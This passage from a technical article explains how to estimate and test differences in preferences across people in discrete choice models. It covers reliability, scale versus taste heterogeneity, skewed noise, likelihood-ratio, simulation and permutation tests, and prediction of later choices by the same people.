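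These ICCs are for single trials, and the differences between them matter less for long tests. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages over ten trials would have a reliability of 0.47 for the noisiest of the 121 people and 0.91 for the steadiest. With 90 trials, the reliabilities would be 0.89 and 0.99.

In choice data, reliability varies between people even if everyone follows the same logit rule and makes the same number of choices. With 20 choices and a between-person variance of 0.25, it is 0.56 for someone with a weight of 0, 0.50 for a weight of 1 and 0.34 for a weight of 2, because people with strong preferences choose more predictably. *RMU — relative measurement uncertainty* (Johansson, 2025) looks at this kind of conditional reliability alongside RMU in the Rasch model, which applies the logit rule to questionnaire answers. Researchers can reduce the variation by offering each person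 options that she finds about equally attractive.

The average can be most misleading when one group's estimates are noisier than another's. If patients choose less consistently than healthy volunteers, a high ICC for the whole sample may mostly reflect the volunteers' reliability. A researcher who wants to relate preference weights to patients' symptom severity should calculate the reliability among the patients alone.

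### ICCs from small samples

Researchers can use every choice in a data set to estimate the noise in people's choices, but the precision of their estimate of the between-person variance depends on the number of people. Suppose the true reliability is 0.50, and a researcher estimates it by subtracting the known sampling variance from the variance of the individual estimates, then dividing the result by the variance of the individual estimates. With 100 people, 95% of her results would lie between 0.33 and 0.61. With ten people, 95% would lie between zero and 0.76.

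Bayesian estimation avoids impossible values such as negative variances, but in a small sample the prior can largely determine the result. The table shows the posterior mean of the reliability under three priors for the between-person variance. In each case, the individual estimates have an observed variance of 0.50 and a known sampling variance of 0.25:

| Prior | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
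| Inverse gamma, shape and scale of 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Flat for the standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverse gamma, shape and scale of 1 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The first prior favours variances very close to zero, though analysts have often used it because it looks uninformative. The third prior gives a probability of less than 2% to variances below 0.25, the value the data suggest. With ten people, changing only the prior moves the task's reliability from "poor" to "good" on the guideline that Waltmann and colleagues use.

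## How choice noise and wrong assumptions pass for differences in taste

Sampling error shrinks as people make more choices, but some errors in estimated preferences don't. If a model misdescribes how people choose, more data only make the wrong estimate more precise. Reliability statistics won't reveal this, because an error that affects a person's choices the same way every time produces stable estimates and a high ICC.

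### Weights multiplied by consistency

A logit model can estimate only the product of a person's weights and her scale. Consider three people choosing between options with two features:

| Person | True weights | Scale | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| David | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Elena | 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 and 4 |

David and Elena choose every option with the same probability, so we can't tell them apart from choice data, however much we collect. Clara and David have the same weights, but the model estimates that David cares twice as much about both features. If one option has an extra unit of the first feature, Clara picks it 73% of the time and David 88%. All three would give up two units of the first feature for one unit of the second.

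If half the population is like Clara and half is like David, the estimated weight on the second feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With enough choices per person, the reliability of these estimates approaches 1, even though everyone has the same tastes.

Hess and Train (2017) define scale heterogeneity in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* as variation across people in how much unrecorded factors affect their choices, relative to the features in the model. Clara's scale may therefore be lower because she responds to things the analyst never recorded, and not necessarily because she is careless. The garbage class is the extreme case, with a scale of zero.

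The same problem arises in IRL, where doubling someone's rewards has the same effect on her behaviour as doubling her inverse temperature.

### Can a model separate scale from taste?

From 1999 onwards, Louviere and colleagues argued in a series of papers that some of the taste heterogeneity in mixed logits was really scale heterogeneity. Fiebig and colleagues (2010) proposed a model for both, the generalised multinomial logit (G-MNL). It writes person n's weight on feature l as

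β_nl = σ_n a_l + (γ + σ_n(1 − γ)) d_nl

Here a_l is the average weight, d_nl is the person's deviation from it, and σ_n is her scale, which follows a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much the scale also affects the deviation. For someone with a scale of 1.5 and a deviation of +1 from an average of 2, the weight is 4.5 if γ is 0 and 4 if γ is 1. Because γ is hard to estimate, many researchers set it to 0, so that the scale multiplies both the average and the deviation.

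Researchers then claimed to have separated the two kinds of heterogeneity with the model. In 2012, Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is impossible. They accept that people may differ in scale, but choices identify only the distribution of the product of scale and weights.

For example, suppose the estimated weights on speed and comfort follow a joint lognormal distribution. The logarithm of each has a variance of 0.36, and their covariance is 0.16. If scale is independent of taste, all of these explanations fit the choices equally well:

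| Variance of log scale | Variance of each log taste | Correlation between log tastes | Variance of log ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.40 |

An analyst who assumes that tastes are uncorrelated, as most users of G-MNL do, will get the middle row whichever explanation is true. With normally distributed tastes and a lognormal scale, the model gives a single answer only because the two distributions have different shapes. Hess and Train explain that the scale parameter then captures whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal.

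Hess and Rose also warn against drawing strong conclusions from which parts of such a model appear to vary. If only the scale appears to vary, the assumed distribution of tastes may have been too rigid to fit real differences. If only tastes appear to vary, their correlations may have absorbed differences in scale. A model in which both vary may fit better than an ordinary mixed logit only because multiplying two distributions gives a more flexible shape.

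Choices can still show that people differ in taste, but not that they differ in scale. If people differed only in scale, their weights on different features would be perfectly correlated. When the estimated weights are less than perfectly correlated, people must trade features off at different rates, assuming the rest of the model is right. In the example above, tastes vary in every row, but the variance of log scale can be zero.

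### Which correlations each model allows

Hess and Train compare the models by the correlations between weights that each one permits:

| Model | Correlations between weights |
|---|---|
| Mixed logit with independent weights | None |
| Scaled logit (only the scale varies) | All weights move in exact proportion |
| G-MNL with uncorrelated tastes | One parameter, for a shared scale |
| Mixed logit with full covariance | Any |
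| Latent-class model | Any, through differences between classes |
| Scale-adjusted latent-class model | Any between classes, and a shared scale within each class |

With six features, a full covariance matrix has 15 correlations, but the usual G-MNL has a single parameter to represent them all. That parameter will reflect any correlation it can fit, whatever the cause. For instance, anglers who care more than average about the number of fish at a site also tend to care more about its scenery. Their tastes make the two weights rise together, much as a difference in scale would.

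The full-covariance mixed logit allows for scale heterogeneity without isolating it. Suppose the weights on rebates and cheap financing have a correlation of 0.3 across appliance buyers. Differences in scale and people who like any kind of discount may raise this correlation, while people who want rebates because they dislike borrowing may lower it, but the analyst sees only the combined result.

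Fiebig and colleagues suggested not scaling the constants that represent a general liking for an option regardless of its features. Hess and Train object that scale, by definition, multiplies everything in the utility except the noise. A model that leaves the constants unscaled may still be useful, but it no longer represents scale heterogeneity.

A researcher can still test whether the G-MNL, with its restrictions, fits as well as a model with a full covariance matrix. According to Hess and Train, an equally good fit shows only that the data don't rule out scale as the sole source of correlation, and a small data set might not rule it out even if the correlation had other sources too. They cite Keane and Wasi (2013), who found that the best-fitting pattern of correlations varied across ten data sets, so it isn't safe to assume a pattern without checking it.

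### Ratios of weights

Dividing one weight by another cancels the scale. If the first feature in the opening example is a euro off the price, Clara, David and Elena would each pay €2 for a unit of the second feature. The variance of the log ratio is likewise the same, 0.40, in every row of the table of lognormal explanations. Researchers can therefore compare people's trade-offs without knowing how much of the spread in weights comes from scale.

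Models need to get the correlations between weights right. In the population of people like Clara and David, the first weight is 1 or 2 and the second is always twice the first, so everyone's ratio is 2. A model that matched the spread of each weight but treated them as independent would give a ratio of 1 for a quarter of people, 2 for half and 4 for the remaining quarter. Hess and Rose warn that models with uncorrelated weights overstate differences in people's trade-offs in this way.

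Analysts can specify the population distribution either for the weights (preference space) or for willingness to pay (WTP space). Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that these are two ways of writing the same utility function. He lists four studies in which preference space fitted better and four in which WTP space did, and argues that the differences in fit came from the distributions the researchers chose.

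For latent-class models, the two versions give identical fits and identical estimates of willingness to pay, unless a class ignores price altogether. The same is true of lognormal weights if the analyst estimates all the correlations. The versions differ if the analyst assumes independence, because this assumption means something different in each:

- **Independent weights** imply that people who are more sensitive to price will pay less for every other feature. If the log weights have equal variances, log willingness to pay has a correlation of −0.71 with the log price weight.
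- **Independent willingness to pay** implies that people who are more sensitive to price are also more sensitive to everything else. With equal log variances, the log weight on another feature has a correlation of +0.71 with the log price weight.

Either assumption, if wrong, biases the estimated distribution of willingness to pay. Hess recommends reporting the implied distributions of both weights and willingness to pay.

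Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price removes differences in scale but keeps real differences in sensitivity to price. If doubling someone's income halves only her weight on price, her willingness to pay (WTP) doubles, but if it halves all her weights, her WTP stays the same. An analyst who adds income to a model in WTP space must decide whether it affects price alone or the scale of every weight. Hess notes that confusing these two effects has led to the mistaken claim that WTP space can't represent differences in price sensitivity between groups.

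### Evidence about noise from outside the choices

Researchers who want to study scale itself need information beyond the choices. Hess and Rose think researchers should be able to separate scale from differences in taste if the same scale also affects a second kind of measurement, such as answers to other survey questions. Linking scale to known characteristics, such as age, is less reliable. Hess and Train point out that if scale also varies randomly, the estimated effect of age on scale can include differences in taste that vary with age.

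Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a related problem in training language models, where the noise varies between prompts instead of between people. A choice between two answers reveals only the difference in their rewards divided by the prompt's noise. Some annotators also say how strongly they prefer an answer, and the method converts each rating into a margin in units of reward:

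score = (difference in reward − margin) / noise

Suppose we know the model's scores for A against B, B against C, and A against C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards. If all three margins are 1, the result is −1/noise, so we can calculate the noise. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they cancel too, and the result is zero whatever the noise is. Khorasani and colleagues prove the general condition for recovering the noise, which is that the margins can't be written as differences between numbers assigned to each answer.

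Most prompts in their training data have only one pair of answers, which can't meet the condition, so they estimate noise from features shared across prompts. They caution that the estimate may reflect errors in their model as well as uncertainty among annotators.

### Tastes that change from choice to choice

The standard mixed logit gives each person one set of weights for all her choices. But people may form their preferences only when they face a choice, or discover them through experience, so the weights could change from one choice to the next. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, study a model with two levels:

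person's average weights ~ Normal(population mean, Σ_B)

weights in one choice ~ Normal(person's average weights, Σ_W)

The matrix Σ_B describes differences between people, and Σ_W describes variation within each person. The usual logit noise comes on top of both.

Repeated choices separate variation between people from variation within a person from one choice to the next. Suppose option A has one more unit of a feature than option B, and the weight on that feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. People choose A 70% of the time whether the weight varies between people or within them. But someone asked twice gives the same answer 64% of the time if all the variation is between people, and 58% of the time if it is all within them.

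The analyst also needs pairs of options that differ by varying amounts to separate within-person variation from logit noise. Suppose option A has one more unit of a feature than the alternative. Someone whose weight on that feature varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 1 chooses A as often as someone with a fixed weight of 0.83. If A has three more units, the first person chooses it 81% of the time and the second 92%, because a change in the weight matters more when the options differ more on the feature.

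If a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next, a model with fixed personal tastes must treat that variation as either choice noise or differences between people. With many choices per person, the model attributes most of it to noise and estimates smaller weights. Suppose people's average weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person's weight also varies between choices with a standard deviation of 1. Fixed-taste estimates from many comparisons between options one unit apart would have a mean of about 0.83 and a standard deviation of about 0.42, so the model would understate how much people differ.

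The model can also create apparent differences in taste. If some people's tastes fluctuate more than others', the people with steadier tastes will appear to care more about a feature. And with only one choice per person, the model can't separate variation within a person from differences between people, so it counts all the within-person variation as differences between people.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two-level model on simulated choices among five options with four features. Two-thirds of the variance in each weight was between people and one-third was within them. They used 250 or 1,000 people with 8 or 16 choices each, and generated 30 data sets for each combination. These are the results from the Bayesian sampler when the weights were only weakly correlated:

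| People and choices per person | Typical error in Σ_B | Typical error in Σ_W |
|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 8 choices | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 250 people, 16 choices | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 people, 8 choices | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 people, 16 choices | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The errors are about twice as large for the within-person variances and covariances as for the between-person ones, even though the within-person variances are half as large. Separating within-person from between-person variation therefore takes a lot of data, even when the model is exactly right.

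Krueger and colleagues also fitted a model in which each person's tastes stay fixed. With 1,000 people and 8 choices each, its predicted choice probabilities for new people put 0.46% of the probability on the wrong options, compared with 0.33% for the two-level model. For new choices by people already in the sample, both models put about 3.5% on the wrong options. They attribute this to shrinkage, which keeps both models from estimating individuals accurately. A researcher who checked only predictions for people already in the sample would have no reason to suspect that their tastes vary from choice to choice. The study doesn't report the fixed-taste model's estimate of Σ_B, so readers can't tell how much of the within-person variation that estimate included.

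### When the noise has the wrong shape

The logit rule assumes that the hidden terms in utility follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long right tail, so an option is more likely to have an unusually large hidden advantage than an unusually large hidden drawback. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, examine what happens if the distribution is the mirror image, with a long left tail.

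With two options, it doesn't matter whether the noise is skewed left or right, because the difference between two noise terms has the same distribution either way. With more options, left-skewed noise makes people more likely to choose the option that looks best on its recorded features. In an example with five pairs of running shoes, the best pair gets 43.7% of sales with right-skewed noise and 52.7% with left-skewed noise.

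An ordinary logit model interprets this as a sign that people care more about the features. Carson and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices by people with identical weights of 1, 2 and 1 and left-skewed noise, then fitted an ordinary logit model:

| Options per choice | Estimated weights |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01, 1.95, 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.37, 2.75, 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.48, 2.99, 1.49 |
| 11 | 1.64, 3.17, 1.57 |

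The estimates grow with the number of options, but their ratios stay close to the true ones. Carson and colleagues prove that the ratios are preserved under certain conditions on how the features vary. Comparing the weights themselves across two surveys could mislead a researcher. If one survey offers two options per question and the other offers eight, the second group will appear to care roughly 50% more about every feature.

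To see whether a wrong assumption about noise can also make tastes appear to differ within one sample, Carson and colleagues mixed the two kinds of noise. They gave everyone the same weights and used a parameter, ρ₀, to set the share of people whose noise is left-skewed. They then fitted a mixed logit with normally distributed weights and used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether letting the weights vary improved the fit by more than chance would explain. They tried five values of ρ₀ from 0 to 1, each with three, five, seven and nine options.

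The test wrongly detected differences in taste when the share of people with left-skewed noise (ρ₀) was at least 0.75 and there were at least seven options. It didn't when ρ₀ was 0.5 or less, or when there were five options or fewer. The false finding doesn't require people to differ in their noise, because it also occurred when everyone's noise was left-skewed (ρ₀ = 1). The results were much the same when the researchers allowed the weights to be correlated.

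Carson and colleagues generated only one sample of 50,000 for each setting, so the experiment doesn't give a false-positive rate. A smaller sample might not produce the error, but a larger one would make it more likely, because the mixed logit fits better than a logit with fixed weights. The usual correction for testing whether a variance is zero wouldn't help, since it assumes the noise has the shape the model specifies.

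Standard practice can lead researchers to look for differences in taste where there are none. The ordinary logit model assumes that removing an option leaves the relative popularity of the others unchanged. If a test rejects this property, analysts often switch to a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary between people. In simulated samples of 500 choices, where everyone had the same weights and the noise was left-skewed, the test rejected the property 30% of the time with five options, 40% with eight and 48% with eleven.

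It is better to compare noise distributions before interpreting the spread of weights. Carson and colleagues found that left-skewed noise fitted better than right-skewed noise in each of six real data sets, though in one case only by about half a point of log-likelihood. One of the six is the vehicle survey in which McFadden and Train found an implausibly large spread of tastes for luggage space. These comparisons used models with fixed weights, so they don't show how much of that spread comes from the noise distribution.

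### Differences in circumstance

A model can also estimate different weights for people because they face different situations. Suppose everyone in a city puts a weight of 1 on saving ten minutes and 1 on getting a seat. Commuters choose between a fast train and one that takes ten minutes longer. In the north, only the fast train has free seats, and in the south, only the slow one does. The analyst has data on travel times but not on seats.

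Northerners gain both time and a seat by taking the fast train, so they choose it 88% of the time. Southerners have to give up a seat to save time, so they choose the fast train 50% of the time. The analyst will conclude that northerners put a weight of 2 on saving time and southerners a weight of 0. Observing the same commuters for another year would only make the estimate of this false difference more precise. A latent-class model might well divide the commuters into two types, even though they differ only in their train service.

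Researchers can fix this problem by giving everyone the same choices and stating the relevant features. If a survey tells people that both trains have seats, northerners and southerners will each choose the fast train 73% of the time, which gives the correct weight of 1.

Random assignment helps if the researcher can't hold everything else constant. Suppose a coin toss decides which train has seats for each commuter on each day. People in both areas then choose the fast train 69% of the time on average. An analyst who still has no data on seats will estimate a weight of about 0.8 for both groups. The false difference between north and south disappears, although both estimates are slightly too low because the missing feature now acts as extra noise.

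A common task has to give people the same information as well as the same options. If the survey doesn't mention seats, southerners may assume from experience that the fast train is crowded, and their answers will show the same false difference. In IRL, a driver who doesn't know about a side road can look like one who dislikes it. Researchers should therefore show all the drivers the same map before recording their routes.

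## Testing whether estimated heterogeneity is real

Even when everyone answers the same questions, a researcher has to show that people's estimated weights vary more than noise alone would produce before claiming that people differ.

### Comparing the spread with the noise

The null hypothesis is that everyone has the same weight. The homogeneity statistic, which medical researchers also use to check whether the results of several trials differ by more than chance, is

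Q = Σ (estimate_i − mean)² / σ_i²

Here σ_i² is the sampling variance of person i's estimate, and the mean gives more weight to more precise estimates. If the null hypothesis is true and the errors are normal, Q follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are people. For 100 people, Q would then average 99 and exceed 123 in only 5% of samples. In the 20-choice example with a taste standard deviation of 0.5, the estimates have a total variance of 0.50, of which 0.25 is sampling variance. Q is therefore about 99 × 0.50/0.25 = 198, a value that would almost never occur from noise alone.

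With few choices per person, the test's result depends heavily on how the researcher calculates σ_i². Suppose all 100 people have a weight of 1. If the researcher uses the large-sample value of 0.25 for everyone, Q exceeds 123 about 40% of the time, because the true variance of the estimates is 0.31. If she calculates each person's sampling variance from that person's own estimate, Q exceeds 123 less than 1% of the time, because the highest estimates get the largest sampling variances.

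When everyone faces the same choice, it is safer to compare the number of times each person picked A:

Q = Σ (count_i − average count)² / (20 × p × (1 − p))

where p is the overall share of choices that went to A. This version has close to the correct error rate and includes people who always picked A. In the example with real differences, it averages about 187.

### The likelihood-ratio test and its boundary

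In most studies, the options have several features and differ from question to question, so researchers instead compare two fitted models, a logit with the same weights for everyone and a mixed logit. They calculate twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the mixed logit has one additional parameter, the usual 5% critical value for this statistic is 3.84.

The usual critical value of 3.84 is too high for testing whether a variance is zero. *Likelihood ratio test for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (2017) explains that the standard theory assumes the true value isn't at the boundary of its possible range, but zero is the lowest possible variance. If people are identical, their choices will vary slightly less than expected in about half of samples. The best-fitting variance is then zero, so the models with and without it fit equally well and the test statistic is zero.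 In the other half, the statistic follows the usual chi-square distribution. To reject 5% of the time overall, the test must reject in 10% of those samples, which gives a critical value of 2.71. A researcher who uses 3.84 has a false-positive rate of only 2.5% but will miss more real differences.

Testing several variances at once requires a mixture of more chi-square distributions. *varTestnlme* (2020), a paper on software for these tests, shows that the proportions in the mixture depend on the model and on how much information the data contain about each parameter. If the estimates of two variances are independent, for example, the critical value is 4.23 instead of 5.99. These values assume large samples of independent people. According to *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), the true distribution can differ from the mixture, and researchers can simulate the true distribution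 instead.

Many programs also print a standard error and t statistic for each standard deviation, but these are a poor substitute for the likelihood-ratio test. Ketz (2019), in *On asymptotic size distortions in the random coefficients logit model*, shows that a nominal 95% confidence interval based on them can cover the true value only 83.65% of the time, even in large samples. The likelihood-ratio test also has a numerical weakness, because the program has to simulate the mixed logit's likelihood. Andersen (2014), in *Obtaining Reliable Likelihood Ratio Tests from Simulated Likelihood Functions*, finds that the results can be inconsistent if the random draws aren't symmetric around their mean, and in many programs they aren't by default. Adding the mirror image of every draw makes them symmetric.

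A significant result shows that the logit with fixed weights fits the data too badly for chance to explain. Differences in taste may be the reason, but Carson and colleagues found that skewed noise can produce the same result.

### Why a positive posterior proves nothing

In a Bayesian analysis, the 95% posterior interval for the standard deviation of tastes usually lies entirely above zero. This would happen even if people were identical, because a standard deviation can't be negative and the usual priors give no probability to exactly zero. Data can't make something probable if the prior has ruled it out. Rouder, Morey and Pratte illustrate this in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models* with an analyst who is certain that a coin doesn't favour heads, and who still gives that possibility no probability after seeing 8 heads in 12 flips.

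Suppose 100 people make 20 choices each and their estimates vary exactly as much as noise predicts. With a flat prior, the standard deviation of preferences across people has a posterior mean of about 0.12 and a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.29. A reader who checks only whether the interval includes zero would conclude that people differ.

The researcher can instead decide in advance what standard deviation would be too small to matter. If she sets the limit at 0.1, the posterior probability that the standard deviation exceeds it is about 55% here, so the data don't show whether the differences are large enough to matter. She can also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under models with and without differences. Both results depend on the prior, so she should repeat the calculations with other reasonable priors.

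### Simulating people who do not differ

Simulation replaces the theoretical distribution of a test statistic with one made for the particular study:

1. Fit a logit with the same weights for everyone.
2. Use it to generate new choices for the same number of people, facing the same options as in the real study.
3. Fit the hierarchical model to the simulated choices, with the same priors and settings as in the real analysis.
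4. Record the estimated standard deviation of tastes.
5. Repeat many times and compare the results with the estimate from the real data.

If 100 people had identical weights and each made 20 choices, a mixed logit fitted by maximum likelihood would estimate the standard deviation of the weights as zero about half the time. But about one sample in seven would give an estimate of at least 0.2, and about one in 20 would give at least 0.26. An estimate of 0.2 would therefore be weak evidence that the weights differ, and an estimate of 0.5 would be strong evidence.

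The procedure also exposes problems with software and with priors that create heterogeneity, such as the inverse Wishart.

However, the simulated choices follow the logit rule exactly. If real choices have a different kind of noise, the comparison will be wrong in the same way as the likelihood-ratio test. Researchers can check for this problem by also simulating choices with other plausible kinds of noise.

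### Simulating people who do

A study that finds no heterogeneity may have been too small to detect it. To find out what the study could have detected, the researcher simulates people with a known spread of tastes and runs the same analysis on the simulated data. Giacobello and Haaf recommend this kind of check in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Workflow for Individual Differences* and describe it as the Bayesian version of power analysis. It tests whether there are enough participants and trials to estimate differences between people.

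For the simple choice between A and B, a calculation can stand in for the simulation. The table shows roughly how often the version of Q based on counts would detect each true standard deviation when the average weight is 1:

| True standard deviation | 100 people, 20 choices | 400 people, 20 choices | 100 people, 80 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 13% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 63% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 99% | over 99% |
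| 0.5 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The last two columns have the same total number of choices, but asking each person more questions is better for detecting small differences. A non-significant result from the smallest study would be good evidence against a standard deviation of 0.5 but only weak evidence against one of 0.2.

A study that detects differences between people should also report how uncertain the size of those differences is. *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity* (Vuorre, Kay and Bolger, 2026) reanalysed how quickly 59 people judged whether positive and negative words described them. People were faster for positive words on average, with a mean difference in log reaction time of −0.16 and a standard deviation across people of 0.12. The 95% bootstrap interval for that standard deviation ran from 0.08 to 0.16. If the average is right and the differences are normally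 distributed, these limits imply that between 2% and 16% of people are slower for positive words.

### Shuffling people's answers

If everyone answers the same questions, a researcher can create a comparison group without fitting a model. She randomly shuffles the answers among participants, separately for each question. The share of people choosing each option stays the same, but each simulated participant combines answers from different people.

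Under the null hypothesis, people have no lasting differences, so it doesn't matter who gave which answer. The researcher therefore shuffles the answers among people, perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the standard deviation of people's totals is at least as large as in the real data. In the 20-choice example with a taste standard deviation of 0.5, the number of times people pick A has a standard deviation of about 2.8. After shuffling, it would be about 2.0, and only one shuffle in 20 would give more than about 2.2.

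This test doesn't assume a logit rule, so skewed noise wouldn't produce false differences in taste as long as the noise was independent across choices and had the same distribution for everyone. The researcher can also use a more sensitive measure than the count of As. In *A Note on Permutation Tests for Variance Components*, Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and Ibrahim (2007) shuffle the labels that assign observations to groups and recalculate the likelihood-ratio statistic each time. The statistic comes from the model, and the shuffles show how large it would be by chance.

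Shuffling works only among people who faced the same options. Suppose half the participants were offered cheap trains and the other half expensive ones. The first half would choose the train more often even if everyone had the same tastes, and shuffling across the halves would make this effect of price look like a lasting difference between people. The researcher should therefore shuffle within each half. When everyone has a unique set of options, as in most records of real journeys, she has to simulate choices from a fitted model instead.

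A shuffle also destroys all lasting differences between people, so it can show that they differ in some way, but not that they differ in how much they mind travel time if they also differ in how much they like cars. *Permutation Tests for Random Effects in Linear Mixed Models* (2011) notes that the method from Fitzmaurice and colleagues has this limit and doesn't extend to data with several random effects. To test only whether people differ in how much they mind travel time, a researcher can simulate data from a model in which only their liking for cars varies.

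### Predicting the same people's later choices

If people have stable preferences, their earlier choices should help predict their later ones. The null hypothesis is that a person's earlier choices don't improve the prediction once we know the features of the options. A researcher can test this by predicting held-out choices both with and without the person's history, as Revelt and Train did with electricity customers.

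*Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) does this with two data sets. The first contains 11,022 trips by 373 people, recorded with a smartphone app. Each person made between 14 and 50 trips, and the modes were car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle and walking. In the second, 2,147 people in the UK each chose six times between free and paid versions of two COVID-19 vaccines or no vaccination.

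They divided the people in each data set into five groups and fitted the models five times, leaving out a different group each time. They also left out the last four trips or the sixth vaccine question of everyone else. This let them test predictions for new people and for new choices by people already in the sample. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the option people chose, for models without demographic information:

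| | Fixed weights | Latent class | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Travel** | | | |
| Gain in log-likelihood | – | 684 | 986 |
| New people | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.739 |
| Same people, history ignored | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Same people, history used | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.857 |
| **Vaccines** | | | |
| Gain in log-likelihood | – | 1,280 | 1,475 |
| New people | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.335 |
| Same people, history ignored | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.330 |
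| Same people, history used | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.465 |

The models with differences in taste fitted much better than the model with fixed weights. Without a person's history, they predicted no better on this measure, and for travel they predicted worse. With the history, they predicted clearly better. Even a short history helped. For new travellers, the mixed logit gave the choice on their fourth trip an average probability of 0.725 without their history and 0.815 after observing the first three trips.

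Average probability can favour a model that is too confident, so Hess and van Cranenburgh also compared the average logarithm of the probabilities, which penalises confident mistakes. On this measure, the mixed logit was slightly worse than the model with fixed weights for new travellers (−0.450 against −0.440), but slightly better for new vaccine respondents (−1.284 against −1.301). Using people's histories improved the mixed logit's score on the final vaccine question from −1.315 to −1.080.

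### Why forecasts for new people are the wrong test

Hess and van Cranenburgh explain the pattern with an example in which two equally common types of people choose the first of two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If we haven't seen any of a person's choices, the best forecast is 0.5, the same as if everyone chose at random. But someone who chose the first option once probably belongs to the first type, so the forecast for her next choice rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The differences between people are large, but they improve forecasts only for people whose earlier choices we know, so poor forecasts for new people don't refute heterogeneity.

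A mixed logit's log-likelihood is its total score for predicting each choice from the same person's earlier choices. Hess and van Cranenburgh calculated how much of the improvement in fit over fixed weights came from this link between a person's choices. The link accounted for more than 90% of the improvement in each of the 14 models with differences in taste, including some with more flexible distributions. For travel, it accounted for more than 100%, because the models predicted single choices worse than fixed weights did.

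A correctly specified mixed logit, estimated on a large sample, shouldn't predict new people's choices worse than a model that gives everyone the same weights. Hess and van Cranenburgh checked this by treating one of their fitted travel models as the truth and simulating 20 data sets from it. In the simulations, the two models predicted new people's trips about equally well. With the real data, the average probability that the mixed logit gave to the chosen trips was 3.3 percentage points lower, a much larger gap than in any of the simulations.

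The likely reason is that the same person's trips resemble one another in ways that stable tastes of the assumed form can't explain. For instance, someone who drives to work usually has to drive home. The mixed logit can reproduce this similarity only by changing the estimated spread of tastes. The standard deviation of people's general liking for the bus was 2.68 in the usual mixed logit, but only 0.02 when the researchers fitted the same model as if every trip came from a different person. The second estimate is imprecise, so the true spread could lie well between the two. The distortion can also go the other way, since the usual model gave a narrower spread than the second one for the weight people put on cost.

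### What a successful prediction shows

If a person's own history improves predictions of her choices, something about those choices persists. This is the relevant test of stable individual differences, because her history wouldn't help if people differed only by chance. But the persistence could also come from habit, consistency or unrecorded circumstances. When Hess and van Cranenburgh added the previous choice to one of their travel models to represent habit, the link between a person's choices fell by only about a fifth, so they couldn't identify the main cause.

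The vaccine data provide a somewhat harder test than the travel data, because the final question combined long waits for free vaccines with high fees for paid ones, which the earlier questions did not. The model still predicted answers to that question much better when it used each person's earlier answers. However, everyone answered all six questions in one sitting, and someone who always picks a free vaccine is easy to predict even if the model has her other weights wrong. Predicting choices in a later session, with different options and a different layout, would rule out more of these alternative explanations for the model's success.

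Small improvements in prediction can be hard to detect. In the 20-choice example, knowing someone's history raises the average probability assigned to her next choice only from about 0.597 to 0.606. Detecting this improvement at two standard errors with the logarithmic score would take roughly 700 held-out choices. A small test that finds no improvement is weak evidence that people have the same preferences.

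| Test | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity statistic | Sampling error as the whole explanation, if the sampling variances are right | Differences in scale or circumstances |
| Likelihood-ratio test | Identical weights, if the logit rule holds | Noise of the wrong shape |
| Simulation with identical people | A spread created by the prior, the software or a small sample | Noise unlike the simulated noise |
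| Simulation with known differences | Differences large enough for the study to detect reliably, if it found none | Smaller differences |
| Shuffled answers | Chance as the source of lasting differences, without assuming a logit rule | Habit, mood or differences in scale |
| Held-out choices by the same people | Differences that don't carry over to new choices | Habit, or circumstances that stay the same |
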